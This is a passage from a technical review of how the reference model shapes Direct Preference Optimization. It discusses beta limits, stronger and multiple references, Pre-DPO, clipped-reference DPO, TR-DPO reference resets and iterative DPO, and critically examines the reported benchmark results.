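The exact expression and the limit differ by at most 0.69/beta. At beta 1, that is under one nat, which is small compared with typical margins.

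Training at a large beta therefore widens the policy gap only for pairs where it is smaller than the reference gap, and stops soon after the policy catches up. Kim and colleagues describe the reference gap as a lower bound for the policy gap. This description fits the large-beta limit well, but at a small beta the loss keeps widening the policy gap far beyond the bound. In the large-beta limit, the loss also resembles the ranking loss of SLiC-HF, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes. The difference is that SLiC-HF uses one target gap for all pairs, while here the reference sets a target for each pair.

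This may explain why the best beta is higher with a stronger reference. When the reference is the policy's own starting model, a large beta makes the gradient from each pair fade once the log-probability gap between the two responses has shifted by a few nats, so the policy learns little. With a stronger reference, the policy can move a long way before it matches the reference's gaps, and a large beta then keeps it from moving much further.

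The grid partly supports this interpretation. While beta × Delta is small, the gradient hardly depends on the reference gap, so the choice of reference should matter less at small betas. At a beta of 0.01, Mistral scored 16.25 with its own reference, 17.18 with Mistral-Instruct and 15.37 with Llama 3. At 0.1, the scores were further apart, at 14.03, 19.58 and 10.99 respectively. Tulu 2 with Mistral-Instruct produced usable text only at betas of 1 and 10, where pairs stop contributing much to the gradient soonest after the policy's margin catches up with the reference's. But Mistral's score with Llama 3 rose by 3.7 points between betas of 1 and 10, where the large-beta limit predicts little change. Logging the starting margins would be a more direct test.

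The limit may also explain why the reference-free loss worked best at an unusually high beta of 100. With the reference gap set to zero, the limit is max(0, −policy gap), so a pair stops affecting training once the policy ranks it correctly. That probably kept the policy close enough to its starting point to stay fluent. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that higher entropy prevents degeneration. But at the entropy objective's optimum for this beta, a response whose reward is one unit higher would be only 1% more likely than its rival, and the trained model's output was clearly nowhere near that random.

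A strong reference can still set poor targets. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that about 45% of reference gaps were negative even for a reference already trained with SimPO. When the gap is negative and beta is large, the policy can meet its target while still favoring the rejected response.

### Compatibility or imitation

Liu and colleagues propose that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, probably through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral-Instruct and the Mistral policy come from the same base model, and Tulu 2 builds on Llama 2. This explanation is based on very few comparisons, with only two policies and two references. The best evidence for it is that Mistral-Instruct helped Mistral and harmed Tulu 2. Tulu 2's gain from Llama 3 is weaker evidence because it was small and could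 be chance.

That small gain is also the basis for their observation that the two models can use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The mathematics does allow this, because the loss needs only the log-probability of each whole response, which both models can compute however they split the text. But comparing the models token by token would no longer make sense.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with two other policies based on Mistral 7B. One alternative reference was Intel's DPO-trained 7B model, also based on Mistral, and the other was SOLAR-0-70B, a much larger model from the Llama 2 family. The scores are averages over four benchmarks that compare the log-probabilities of fixed answers:

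| Reference | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 65.84 | 66.10 |
| Policy's own SFT model | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel's DPO-trained 7B | 70.13 | 69.72 |

The related model was again the best reference, and the larger one made little difference. Kim and colleagues attribute the Intel model's result to its preference training rather than its ancestry. The Intel model differs from SOLAR in both respects, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

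Imitation of the reference would explain the Mistral result more simply. Mistral's best score of 20.25 is close to its reference's 20.55. In the derivation, the optimal policy approaches the reference as beta grows, so a large beta should work well whenever the reference is better than the policy. Two models from the same base also need smaller changes to match each other's preferences, and compatibility could mean no more than that here. Still, training uses only one number per pair from the reference, so this would be very indirect imitation.

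In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used their best DPO-trained Mistral as the reference and trained the original SFT model again. The new policy scored 16.75 at beta 1, compared with 16.24 for its reference, and between 14.80 and 15.20 at the other four betas. They read the 16.75 as further evidence for stronger references, but the half-point gain over the reference is far smaller than the noise. The reference had also trained on the same pairs, which *Pre-DPO* (2025) found to be an advantage regardless of the reference's strength. Neither experiment shows a policy clearly surpassing its reference. A developer who already has the stronger model could run DPO on it directly, and comparing the two approaches would show whether using it as a reference is worthwhile.

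In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B online, on responses that it generated during training, with a separate reward model providing the preferences. They tested a "gold" reference model, which they had trained from the same base until it stopped improving. Despite the shared base, it did not reliably beat the ordinary SFT reference. They fixed beta at 0.1, and a larger value might have made better use of the gold model, although Mistral also gained from its stronger reference at 0.1.

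### Must the reference match the data?

Xu, Li and colleagues argue that the best reference is the model that generated the responses. When they used the current generating model as the reference, the win rate rose from 77.2% to 89.5% against human summaries and from 90.6% to 93.5% on helpfulness prompts. The same reward model supplied the training preferences and judged the results. They updated the reference at every step, so the gain may also come from a looser constraint on how far the policy could move from the SFT model.

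The DPO derivation does not require the reference to have produced the data, because the Bradley–Terry model applies to any two responses. But the choice of reference does change the learned policy. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and the generating model assigns them equal probability, but the chosen reference favors one by 4 nats. With unlimited data, DPO gives the policy the same 4-nat preference at every beta. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, define the reference as the policy that generated the responses, so they treat this preference as an error and class DPO as sensitive to a misspecified reference. A developer who chose the reference as an anchor, however, intends the policy to inherit the preference.

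The reference model often cannot match the model that generated the data. In UltraFeedback, for example, each prompt has responses from several language models, so no single model generated the dataset. When the source is unknown, Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate a reference by fine-tuning on the dataset's responses.

Fine-tuning on the preference data before DPO can help a lot. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a Llama 2 7B model on a safety dataset. With a general SFT model as both starting policy and reference, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time. After they fine-tuned that model on the dataset's safe responses, DPO reached 71.8%. The starting policy improved along with the reference, so it is hard to tell what caused the gain, and the reference may have had little to do with it.

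They then kept the fine-tuned model, replaced the dataset's responses with the model's own, and had a reward model label them. Safety rose to 86.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from −1.62 to −3.22. This is closer to a test of matching, although the source of the labels changed too.

### Several references at once

If no single model is the right anchor, a developer could combine several. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, start from an objective with a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference. They considered its exact solution too difficult and used a lower bound on the objective, which leads to DPO with a "virtual" reference:

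`virtual reference = 1 / (sum of weight / reference probability)`

This is a weighted harmonic mean. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) point out in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* that an exact solution exists, crediting Aminian and colleagues. It uses the geometric mean, which averages log-probabilities, so the combined reference gap in the DPO loss is the weighted average of the individual gaps.

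The geometric and harmonic means of two reference models' probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose one reference gives the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −120 and −116, a gap of −4, and the other gives −150 and −130, a gap of −20. With equal weights, the geometric mean has a gap of −12. The harmonic mean has a gap of −20, because the smaller probability dominates each average. The second model gives both responses the smaller probability, so the first has almost no influence.

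Le and colleagues found that log-probabilities from different model families can differ by hundreds of nats, which destabilized training. They therefore clip the second reference's log-probability to within a certain percentage of the first's. On a small dataset, DPO with a Llama policy ranked 54% of test pairs correctly:

| Second reference | Without clipping | With the best clipping |
|---|---|---|
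| Another Llama model | 51% | 56% |
| Mistral | 45% | 61% |

Clipping turned the unrelated model from the worse reference into the better one. This suggests that some apparent incompatibility between models is a mismatch in the scale of their log-probabilities, which clipping can correct. But the results varied by about 5 points between runs, and ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of generated text. On general benchmarks, using three references together improved on DPO by about one point for 7B models. For the 1.1B TinyLlama, adding Mistral as a second reference gained only 0.2 points.

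Wu and Echarghaoui compared multi-reference methods with ordinary DPO, using seven reference models from five families and a 0.5B Qwen policy. On a safety dataset, ordinary DPO beat every multi-reference method when it used any one of six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, one multi-reference variant performed best, though with modest statistical support, while Le and colleagues' original method failed numerically within five batches.

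The choice of single reference made little difference either, except for Phi-3, which often strongly favored the wrong response in a pair and gave the worst results. Llama, Mistral and Yi models worked about as well for the Qwen policy as other Qwen models did, which is evidence against a general need for the reference to be compatible with the policy. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent and that the policy learns mostly from the preference data.

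That conclusion may depend on their settings. They trained on only 5,000 pairs, did not fully tune beta and measured only ranking accuracy. Their loss also averages log-probabilities over tokens. Unless beta is large enough to compensate, this keeps beta × Delta near zero, and almost any reference will give the same gradient.

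## How the reference model weights the training pairs

In DPO, the reference model affects training only through the weight of each pair in the gradient. Written with the two gaps, that weight is

`weight = sigmoid(beta × (reference gap − policy gap))`

The weight is above one half when the log-probability margin of the chosen response over the rejected one is larger under the reference than under the policy, and below one half when it is smaller. A reference that differs from the starting policy therefore gives the pairs unequal weights from the first step.

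### Training twice from the same starting point

Pan, Shen and colleagues make use of this in *Pre-DPO*. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the SFT model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO.
2. Freeze the trained model and use it as the new reference, called the guiding reference model.
3. Return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guide as the reference.

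The second run starts with the SFT model as the policy and the guide as the reference. For each pair, the policy gap and the reference gap therefore differ by the margin that the first run achieved. The table gives the resulting starting weights for three pairs.

| Margin after the first run | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.05 | Beta 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| +5 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
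| −10 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Pairs that the first run learned well get the most weight, and pairs that it moved in the wrong direction get the least. In ordinary DPO, pairs that the policy learns quickly lose weight first.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. For the base models, they fine-tuned on a chat dataset and then used the UltraFeedback pairs. For the Instruct versions, they sampled six responses per prompt from the model itself and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

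| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO guide | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The policy outscored its guide in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. On Arena-Hard, it did so in seven of eight, by 2.6 points on average. Most of the individual gains are within the noise, but their consistency is hard to attribute to chance. The baselines are also stronger than in many such papers, because Pan and colleagues searched seven betas and several learning rates for DPO as well as for their own method.

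Pre-DPO takes twice as much training as DPO, so the paper also reports results for ordinary DPO trained for two epochs. With the Llama SFT model, the second epoch raised the score from 10.5 to 11.0, compared with 12.5 for Pre-DPO. With Llama Instruct, it lowered the score from 36.3 to 35.2, compared with 39.3 for Pre-DPO. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain Pre-DPO's higher scores. The check covers only the smaller model and the DPO guide, and it doesn't account for the second hyperparameter search that Pre-DPO needs.

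Another experiment tested whether the guide must have seen the same pairs. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into random halves, A and B, and trained a 3B Qwen model on each:

| Training half | DPO | Guide trained on the same half | Guide trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

The paper concludes that a guide works better on pairs it has already seen, but the differences are only 1.0 and 0.3 points. Ordinary DPO scored 2.3 points higher on one random half than on the other, so the experiment is too noisy to settle the question.

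### Guide or constraint

Pan and colleagues describe the new reference as a guide with foresight and the usual one as a constraint that increasingly holds the policy back. The loss is the same in both cases, but the policy starts at a different point relative to the reference. Once the policy gap exceeds the new reference's gap, the new reference restrains the policy as the usual one does.

The best betas fit this description. They were between 0.005 and 0.05 for ordinary DPO and between 0.05 and 0.2 for Pre-DPO. Pre-DPO's best beta was larger in seven of the eight comparisons with DPO on the same model, and 40 times larger for the Qwen SFT model. As with the stronger borrowed references in the previous section, a large beta allows a lot of movement up to the reference's gaps but little beyond them.

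The KL penalty in the derivation now refers to the guide. A policy identical to the guide would have no penalty at all, however far the guide had moved from the SFT model. If both runs reached their exact optimum for the same reward, the two shifts would add up:

`1 / combined beta = 1 / first beta + 1 / second beta`

For the Qwen SFT model with a DPO guide, the betas were 0.005 and 0.2, which gives a combined beta of 0.0049. In theory, Pre-DPO would end at the same policy as a single DPO run at 0.0049, and the 0.2 in the configuration file would greatly overstate how closely the policy is tied to the SFT model. The theory also predicts almost no gain over the first run, so the measured gain of 2.6 points, if real, must come from the path training takes on limited data.

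Pan and colleagues compared the final weights on the training pairs, evaluated at beta 0.01, and found a higher mean and median for Pre-DPO. They interpret this as better use of the data, but the guide's reference gaps are generally wider than the SFT model's, and wider gaps raise the weights automatically. Pan and colleagues did not measure KL from either model.

### Pairs on which the reference favors the rejected response

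A negative reference gap makes a pair lose weight sooner. Suppose the reference gap is −20, beta is 0.1 and training has raised the policy gap to −5. The margin is 15, so the weight has fallen to 0.18. But the policy still gives the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction.

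Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and found that such pairs often stay misranked. In the Pythia run they show in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs when the validation loss was at its lowest. To correct the pair in the example, training must reduce its loss from 0.693 to 0.127.

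The KL-penalized objective can leave some pairs misranked even at its optimum, because the best-fitting margin depends on how strongly annotators agree. With a reference gap of −20 and a beta of 0.1, the policy should rank the pair correctly only if more than 88% of annotators choose the preferred response. At a beta of 0.01, the threshold falls to 55%. Most errors in real models, however, occur because training stops far short of the optimum. On one dataset, the released Zephyr model ranked 42% of pairs correctly, whereas Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfectly trained model would rank between 90% and 100% correctly, depending on beta.

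The reference gap can also be negative because the preferred response is longer, even if the reference has not misjudged the responses. If the reference assigns tokens an average log-probability of −1 in both responses, a preferred response of 120 tokens and a rejected one of 100 have a gap of −20. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer. Pan and colleagues found that the lengths in an UltraFeedback pair differ on average by 47% of the longer response, compared with 22% to 30% in the pairs they sampled from the Instruct models. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that reference gaps were closer to zero and less spread out when a single model had regenerated the responses. The reference therefore has less influence on the weights in such datasets.

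### Clipped-reference DPO

Yuan and colleagues propose ignoring the reference gap whenever it is negative:

`loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (policy gap − max(0, reference gap)))`

They call the method HyPO, but it has nothing to do with Hybrid Preference Optimization, so the name used here is clipped-reference DPO. It matches DPO on pairs where the reference favors the preferred response, and it becomes a reference-free loss on the others. For the example pair, at beta 0.1, the weights develop as follows:

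| Policy gap | DPO weight | Clipped weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| +20 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Clipping matters much less when beta is small. At a beta of 0.01 and a policy gap of −5, the weight is 0.46 for DPO and 0.51 for the clipped loss, so premature satisfaction is a serious problem at this beta only for pairs with very negative reference gaps.

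In the best-controlled test, which used that smaller beta, Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B SFT model on UltraFeedback with each loss, keeping all other settings identical. The clipped model won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. The table also includes DPO with an added likelihood term on the preferred responses, and the full version of the new method, which also uses a reference already trained with SimPO and subtracts a fixed 10 nats from every margin.

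| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Pairs the policy ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3% |
| Clipping only | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4% |
| Full version | 34.7 | 33.6 | – |

Clipping alone raised the length-controlled score by 4.5 points, compared with 10.4 for the full version. The headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four models, is for the full version.

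The comparison doesn't include ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, which would be Pre-DPO with a SimPO guide. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, that method scored 12.4 points above DPO without any clipping. The full version, with clipping, gained 10.1 points on a model of the same family and size. The setups differ, but the reference may account for much of the full version's advantage.

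Tuning may account for some of it too. Yuan and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1 as betas for DPO, whereas Pan and colleagues found 0.005 best for both of their SFT models. Clipping improved ranking accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, which is less than the improvement from halving beta from 0.02 to 0.01 in the 2024 sweep on Mistral. A DPO run at a smaller beta would show whether clipping does more than weaken the KL constraint.

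However, the full version scored lower than DPO on GSM8K, by 5.0 points with the Llama 3 SFT model and 3.2 points with Llama 3 Instruct. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the raw AlpacaEval score rose by 16.5 points but the length-controlled score rose by only 3.8, which suggests that the responses became longer. Clipping would tend to lengthen responses if many of the affected pairs have a negative gap because the preferred response is longer.

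### What clipping does to the KL interpretation

In ordinary DPO, all reference gaps come from one probability distribution. For any three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the gap for A over C therefore equals the gap for A over B plus the gap for B over C. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C, and the reference gaps for these pairs are +10 and −15. The gap for A over C is then −5. Clipping the negative gaps to zero changes the three gaps to 10, 0 and 0. No model can have these gaps because they don't add up, so there is no single reference model from which to measure a KL penalty.

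With one pair per prompt, some distribution has the clipped gaps, but which one depends on the labels. If the reference favors B over A by 20 nats and annotators are evenly split, DPO's optimum keeps the 20-nat preference. The clipped loss uses a reference gap of 20 nats for each vote for B and 0 for each vote for A, so its optimum favors B by only 10 nats. This holds at every beta, so even a very large beta would not bring the policy back to the reference.

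### The case for the original reference signal

When the reference disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify this noise because it pushes hardest on these pairs. *AlphaDPO* (2024) adds that discarding the reference may remove knowledge about language that helps distinguish similar responses.

Correctly labeled pairs can be harmful too. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked pairs from easy to hard by their loss under DPO models that had not trained on them. Four SFT models did better after training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback than on all of it. On a smaller dataset, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, so mislabeling was probably not the main problem. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model, so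 larger models could use more of the hard pairs.

Pan and colleagues cite this work in support of their weights, but the match is imperfect because their guide has trained on the pairs it weights and may have memorized some of the hard ones. Still, Pre-DPO can lower the weight of a hard pair that clipping would raise. If the SFT gap is −20 and a first DPO run moves it to −22, the pair's starting weight at beta 0.1 is 0.45 under Pre-DPO and 0.88 under clipped-reference DPO with the SFT reference.

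*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence against emphasizing hard pairs. Giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward misranks led to worse results than DPO, and giving them less weight led to better ones. However, the increase in weight was much stronger than the reduction. At beta 0.01, the reduction lowers the gradient by only about 7% at a margin of zero and 9% at a margin of −50. Such a small difference between pairs probably doesn't explain the reported gains.

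Ranking more pairs correctly does not always raise the win rate. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with the reference gap multiplied by factors from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights stayed close to their starting values. When the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

Pre-DPO and clipping both raise the average weight, which could explain the gains reported for both even though they treat hard pairs differently. Comparing them with ordinary DPO at equal KL from the SFT model would show how much of the gain comes from emphasizing the right pairs and how much from moving further from the SFT model.

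A developer can also improve the reference signal, without giving up its KL interpretation, by choosing a better checkpoint from the SFT run. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often a poor choice, because a model can learn to imitate good responses without learning to tell them apart from bad ones. *Select Before Use* (2026) instead selects a checkpoint by how well it already matches the preferences, which raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms with Zephyr's recipe.

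## Updating the reference model during training

Pre-DPO replaces the reference model once, between two training runs. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) proposed changing it during a single run. Their method, TR-DPO, is named after trust-region optimization, which limits how far each step can move from the latest solution. TR-DPO has two versions.

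The soft update blends the policy's weights into the reference after every training step:

`new reference = alpha × policy + (1 − alpha) × old reference`

An alpha of 0 gives ordinary DPO. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every tau steps. In both versions, the policy continues training. A developer can no longer compute the reference log-probabilities in advance, but the updates themselves added only 3% to 4% to the training time on UltraFeedback.

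### The argument from vanishing curvature

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that once DPO has started to make both responses in a pair less likely, the shape of the loss makes this hard to reverse. If w is a pair's sigmoid weight, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is

`curvature = beta² × w × (1 − w)`

At beta 0.1, the curvature of the DPO loss falls from 0.0025 at a margin of zero to 0.00007 at a margin of 50. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that a run that has started to lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses gets stuck in this flat region. Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns the margin to zero and restores the curvature.

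The argument is incomplete because resetting the reference model also restores the gradient, which still only raises the margin. The gradient can do this by making the preferred response more likely or the rejected one less likely, and a reset doesn't favor either.

A toy problem in the TR-DPO paper provides more direct evidence. It repeats the recurrent-network test of Rafailov and colleagues, in which seven possible action sequences lie outside the single training pair. Averaged over 100 seeds, ordinary DPO again moved probability to those seven. TR-DPO, with an alpha of 0.6 or a tau of 8, made them less likely and the preferred sequence more likely. Rafailov and colleagues had seen DPO move probability to the seven sequences at betas as low as 0.01, so lowering beta may not be enough to prevent it.

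### What repeated resets do to beta

The shifts from Pre-DPO's two runs add up if both runs reach their exact optimum, and the same is true of the stages between resets. If k stages all learn the same reward r exactly, at the same beta, the result is

`policy ∝ original reference × exp(k × r / beta)`

This is the solution of a single DPO run at beta/k. Ten stages at beta 0.1 would therefore give the same policy as one stage at 0.01. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives the general version, in which each stage has its own reward and the rewards add up.

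Real stages end long before they reach the exact solution, but resetting the reference has a similar loosening effect through the gradient. Right after a reset, every pair has a weight of one half and a gradient of −beta/2. Suppose beta is 0.05 and the policy's margin over the SFT model on some pair has reached 100 nats. With a fixed reference, the pair's weight falls to 0.7%. If training covers the same distance in 15 equal stages, the margin never exceeds 6.7 nats within a stage, and the weight never falls below 41%.

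With very frequent resets, the loss behaves like −beta × Delta/2, which has no minimum. Apart from the factor beta, this is the zero-beta limit of Kruzhilov's loss, which gave the least stable run in his comparison. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found training unstable at an alpha of 0.9 and at taus below 16. Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, so beta should have little effect here, and the learning rate and number of steps should determine how far the policy moves.

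### Results with Pythia

Gorbatovski and colleagues first tuned alpha and tau on Pythia 2.8B with a beta of 0.05. They trained for one epoch on HH-RLHF or TL;DR and used GPT-4 to compare the results with those of ordinary DPO on 500 test prompts. Alphas of 0.5 to 0.6 worked best overall, as did a tau of 512. More aggressive updates did badly on TL;DR, where an alpha of 0.8 won 19% of comparisons and lost 75%.

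They then used an alpha of 0.6 and a tau of 512 for all three model sizes. The table gives TR-DPO's share of wins minus its share of losses, in percentage points:

| Model | HH-RLHF, soft | HH-RLHF, hard | TL;DR, soft | TL;DR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| Pythia 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 8.4% on TL;DR comes from the hard update on the 6.9B model. Each difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so this gain is about two standard errors. The soft update did worse than DPO by almost as much on the same model and dataset.

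The timing of the reset makes the 8.4-point gain hard to interpret. With 73,396 pairs in batches of 128, training on TL;DR takes about 573 steps, so a tau of 512 resets the reference only once, when 89% of the run is over. The learning rate is falling towards zero by then, and the remaining steps contribute less than 2% of the learning rate summed over the run. The policies trained with and without the reset should therefore be almost the same. Yet the hard update improved IPO by 14.3 points at the same model size and tau, which is too much to attribute to the choice of test prompts. Variation between training runs could explain it, but checking that would require repeating the runs with several seeds.

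On the 2.8B model, fewer resets gave better results on TL;DR:

| Tau | Resets during training | TR-DPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 152 | 298 |
| 128 | 4 | 184 | 249 |
| 256 | 2 | 212 | 224 |
| 512 | 1 | 237 | 210 |

The result in the last row has a one-sided p-value of 0.049, uncorrected for the 12 settings of alpha and tau tested on this dataset.

### Quality at the same KL

Resetting the reference model loosens the constraint, so a fair test of TR-DPO has to compare it with ordinary DPO at several betas. Gorbatovski and colleagues made this comparison on HH-RLHF with Pythia 2.8B. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model, and GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

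At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. As KL increased, DPO's quality began to fall earlier, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak. This is better evidence for TR-DPO than the win rates at a single beta, because no beta in the DPO sweep matched TR-DPO's best quality. TR-DPO also generally produced shorter responses at a given KL, although the soft update at a beta of 0.01 led to repeated words.

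TR-DPO at a beta of 0.03 ended at about the same KL as DPO at 0.01. The formula for exact stages predicts this for the hard update. Training on HH-RLHF takes about 1,256 steps, so a tau of 512 divides it into three stages, and dividing the beta of 0.03 by three gives 0.01. The agreement may be partly luck, because the last stage has only 232 steps and no stage is likely to reach its exact solution.

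Under the formula, the two policies should also be identical, but TR-DPO had higher quality ratings and gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected responses. On this task, resetting the reference seems to change which responses gain probability as well as how far the policy moves. The result needs replication, since it comes from one small model and 150 prompts. Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO did worse than ε-DPO at equal KL.

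### Results with Llama 3

The largest reported gain for TR-DPO is on Llama 3 8B, which Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned on a chat dataset and then trained on UltraFeedback. The table also includes MixEval, a mixture of existing benchmarks:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MixEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.5 | 3.2 | 64.8 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 71.2 |
| TR-DPO, soft (alpha 0.8) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 71.1 |
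| TR-DPO, hard (tau 32) | 27.7 | 20.2 | 71.3 |

The hard update gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but made almost no difference on MixEval. Both versions scored lower than DPO on the GSM8K questions in MixEval (74.2 and 72.0, against 78.0).

The best settings here updated the reference model much more aggressively than with Pythia. A tau of 32 gives 14 resets in an epoch of about 478 steps, dividing training into 15 stages. AlpacaEval scores rose from 20.3 with one reset to 27.7 with 14, then fell to 26.4 at a tau of 16. In theory, going from two stages to 15 lowers the nominal beta from one half to one fifteenth of its configured value. A smaller beta with a fixed reference might therefore have produced much of the gain.

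The baselines in the TR-DPO paper don't rule out that well-tuned DPO would do as well on Llama 3. Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the DPO scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from the SimPO paper and did not run their own sweep of beta on Llama 3. Two later studies, which proposed LSC-DPO and clipped-reference DPO, reported AlpacaEval scores of 19.2 and 24.3 for ordinary DPO in similar setups. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, TR-DPO gained 18.6 points over the untrained model with soft updates and 17.9 with hard ones. The carefully tuned DPO baseline in the AdaDPO study also gained 17.9. These comparisons across papers are rough, but they provide little evidence that TR-DPO beats well-tuned DPO on Llama 3.

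A looser constraint can't easily explain the results for soft updates. If the policy moves steadily, the reference lags behind it by (1 − alpha)/alpha steps, which is nine steps at an alpha of 0.1 and a quarter of a step at 0.8. Both lags are short enough that the weights should stay near one half, yet the AlpacaEval score was 17.2 at an alpha of 0.1 and 27.3 at 0.8. Plotting the measured KL for each alpha would show whether the policies moved different distances despite their similar weights.

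### Replacing the reference between datasets

Developers can also replace the reference model between training stages that use different data. Kim and colleagues proposed this method as stepwise DPO (sDPO). The model from each stage becomes both the starting policy and the reference for the next.

Training SOLAR 10.7B on about 12,000 OpenOrca pairs and then on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs gave an average score of 74.31 on the four log-probability benchmarks also used to test other reference models. DPO on all the data at once averaged 72.67. OpenOrca was the easier dataset, in that the initial model already ranked a larger share of its pairs correctly. TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, accounted for about 70% of the difference in average scores.

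When Kim and colleagues divided the same data at random, the average was 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO, so replacing the reference was not enough to produce a gain. The easy-to-hard order may explain the gain, but they did not test that order with a fixed reference.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* does include this test, for a model that describes images. Its training data came in easy, medium and hard stages. The table gives the percentage of 300 responses that mentioned objects not in the image:

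| | Reference fixed | Reference replaced at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data not sorted | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Data sorted by difficulty | 9.67 | 7.00 |

Replacing the reference again made no difference without sorting. With sorting, it reduced the number of such responses from 29 to 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Keeping or replacing the reference in iterative DPO

In iterative DPO, the latest policy writes new responses in each round, and annotators or a reward model choose the preferred ones. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the choice of reference model as a choice between two objectives. Keeping the initial model as the reference preserves the KL-regularized objective. Replacing it with the latest policy after every round limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total change, so in the long run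 training maximizes the reward alone.

The paper trains models to solve mathematics problems using code, where a program can check the final answer. It reports that replacing the reference model improved results on test problems similar to the training data, but notes that stronger KL regularization is known to reduce overfitting and forgetting on other tasks. Replacing the reference model is therefore easier to justify when the reward is reliable and the developer mainly cares about one type of task.

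Unreliable labels weaken the case for replacing the reference model. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds at a beta of 0.1, using the latest policy as the reference and flipping 10% of the labels at random. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. With a fixed reference, this much label noise should limit the margin on an otherwise clear pair to about 22 nats, but training on similar pairs can add another 22 after each replacement.

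Fu and Xue propose using a weighted average of all the policies so far as the reference. They learn the weights from the preference data and add an entropy term that keeps any single policy from dominating. With the best entropy setting, the final model beat the SFT model in 68.4% of comparisons. Without the entropy term, the weights tended to collapse onto one policy and the win rate was 63.0%. The baselines did not include iterative DPO with the SFT model as a fixed reference, so that simpler reference might have worked as well.

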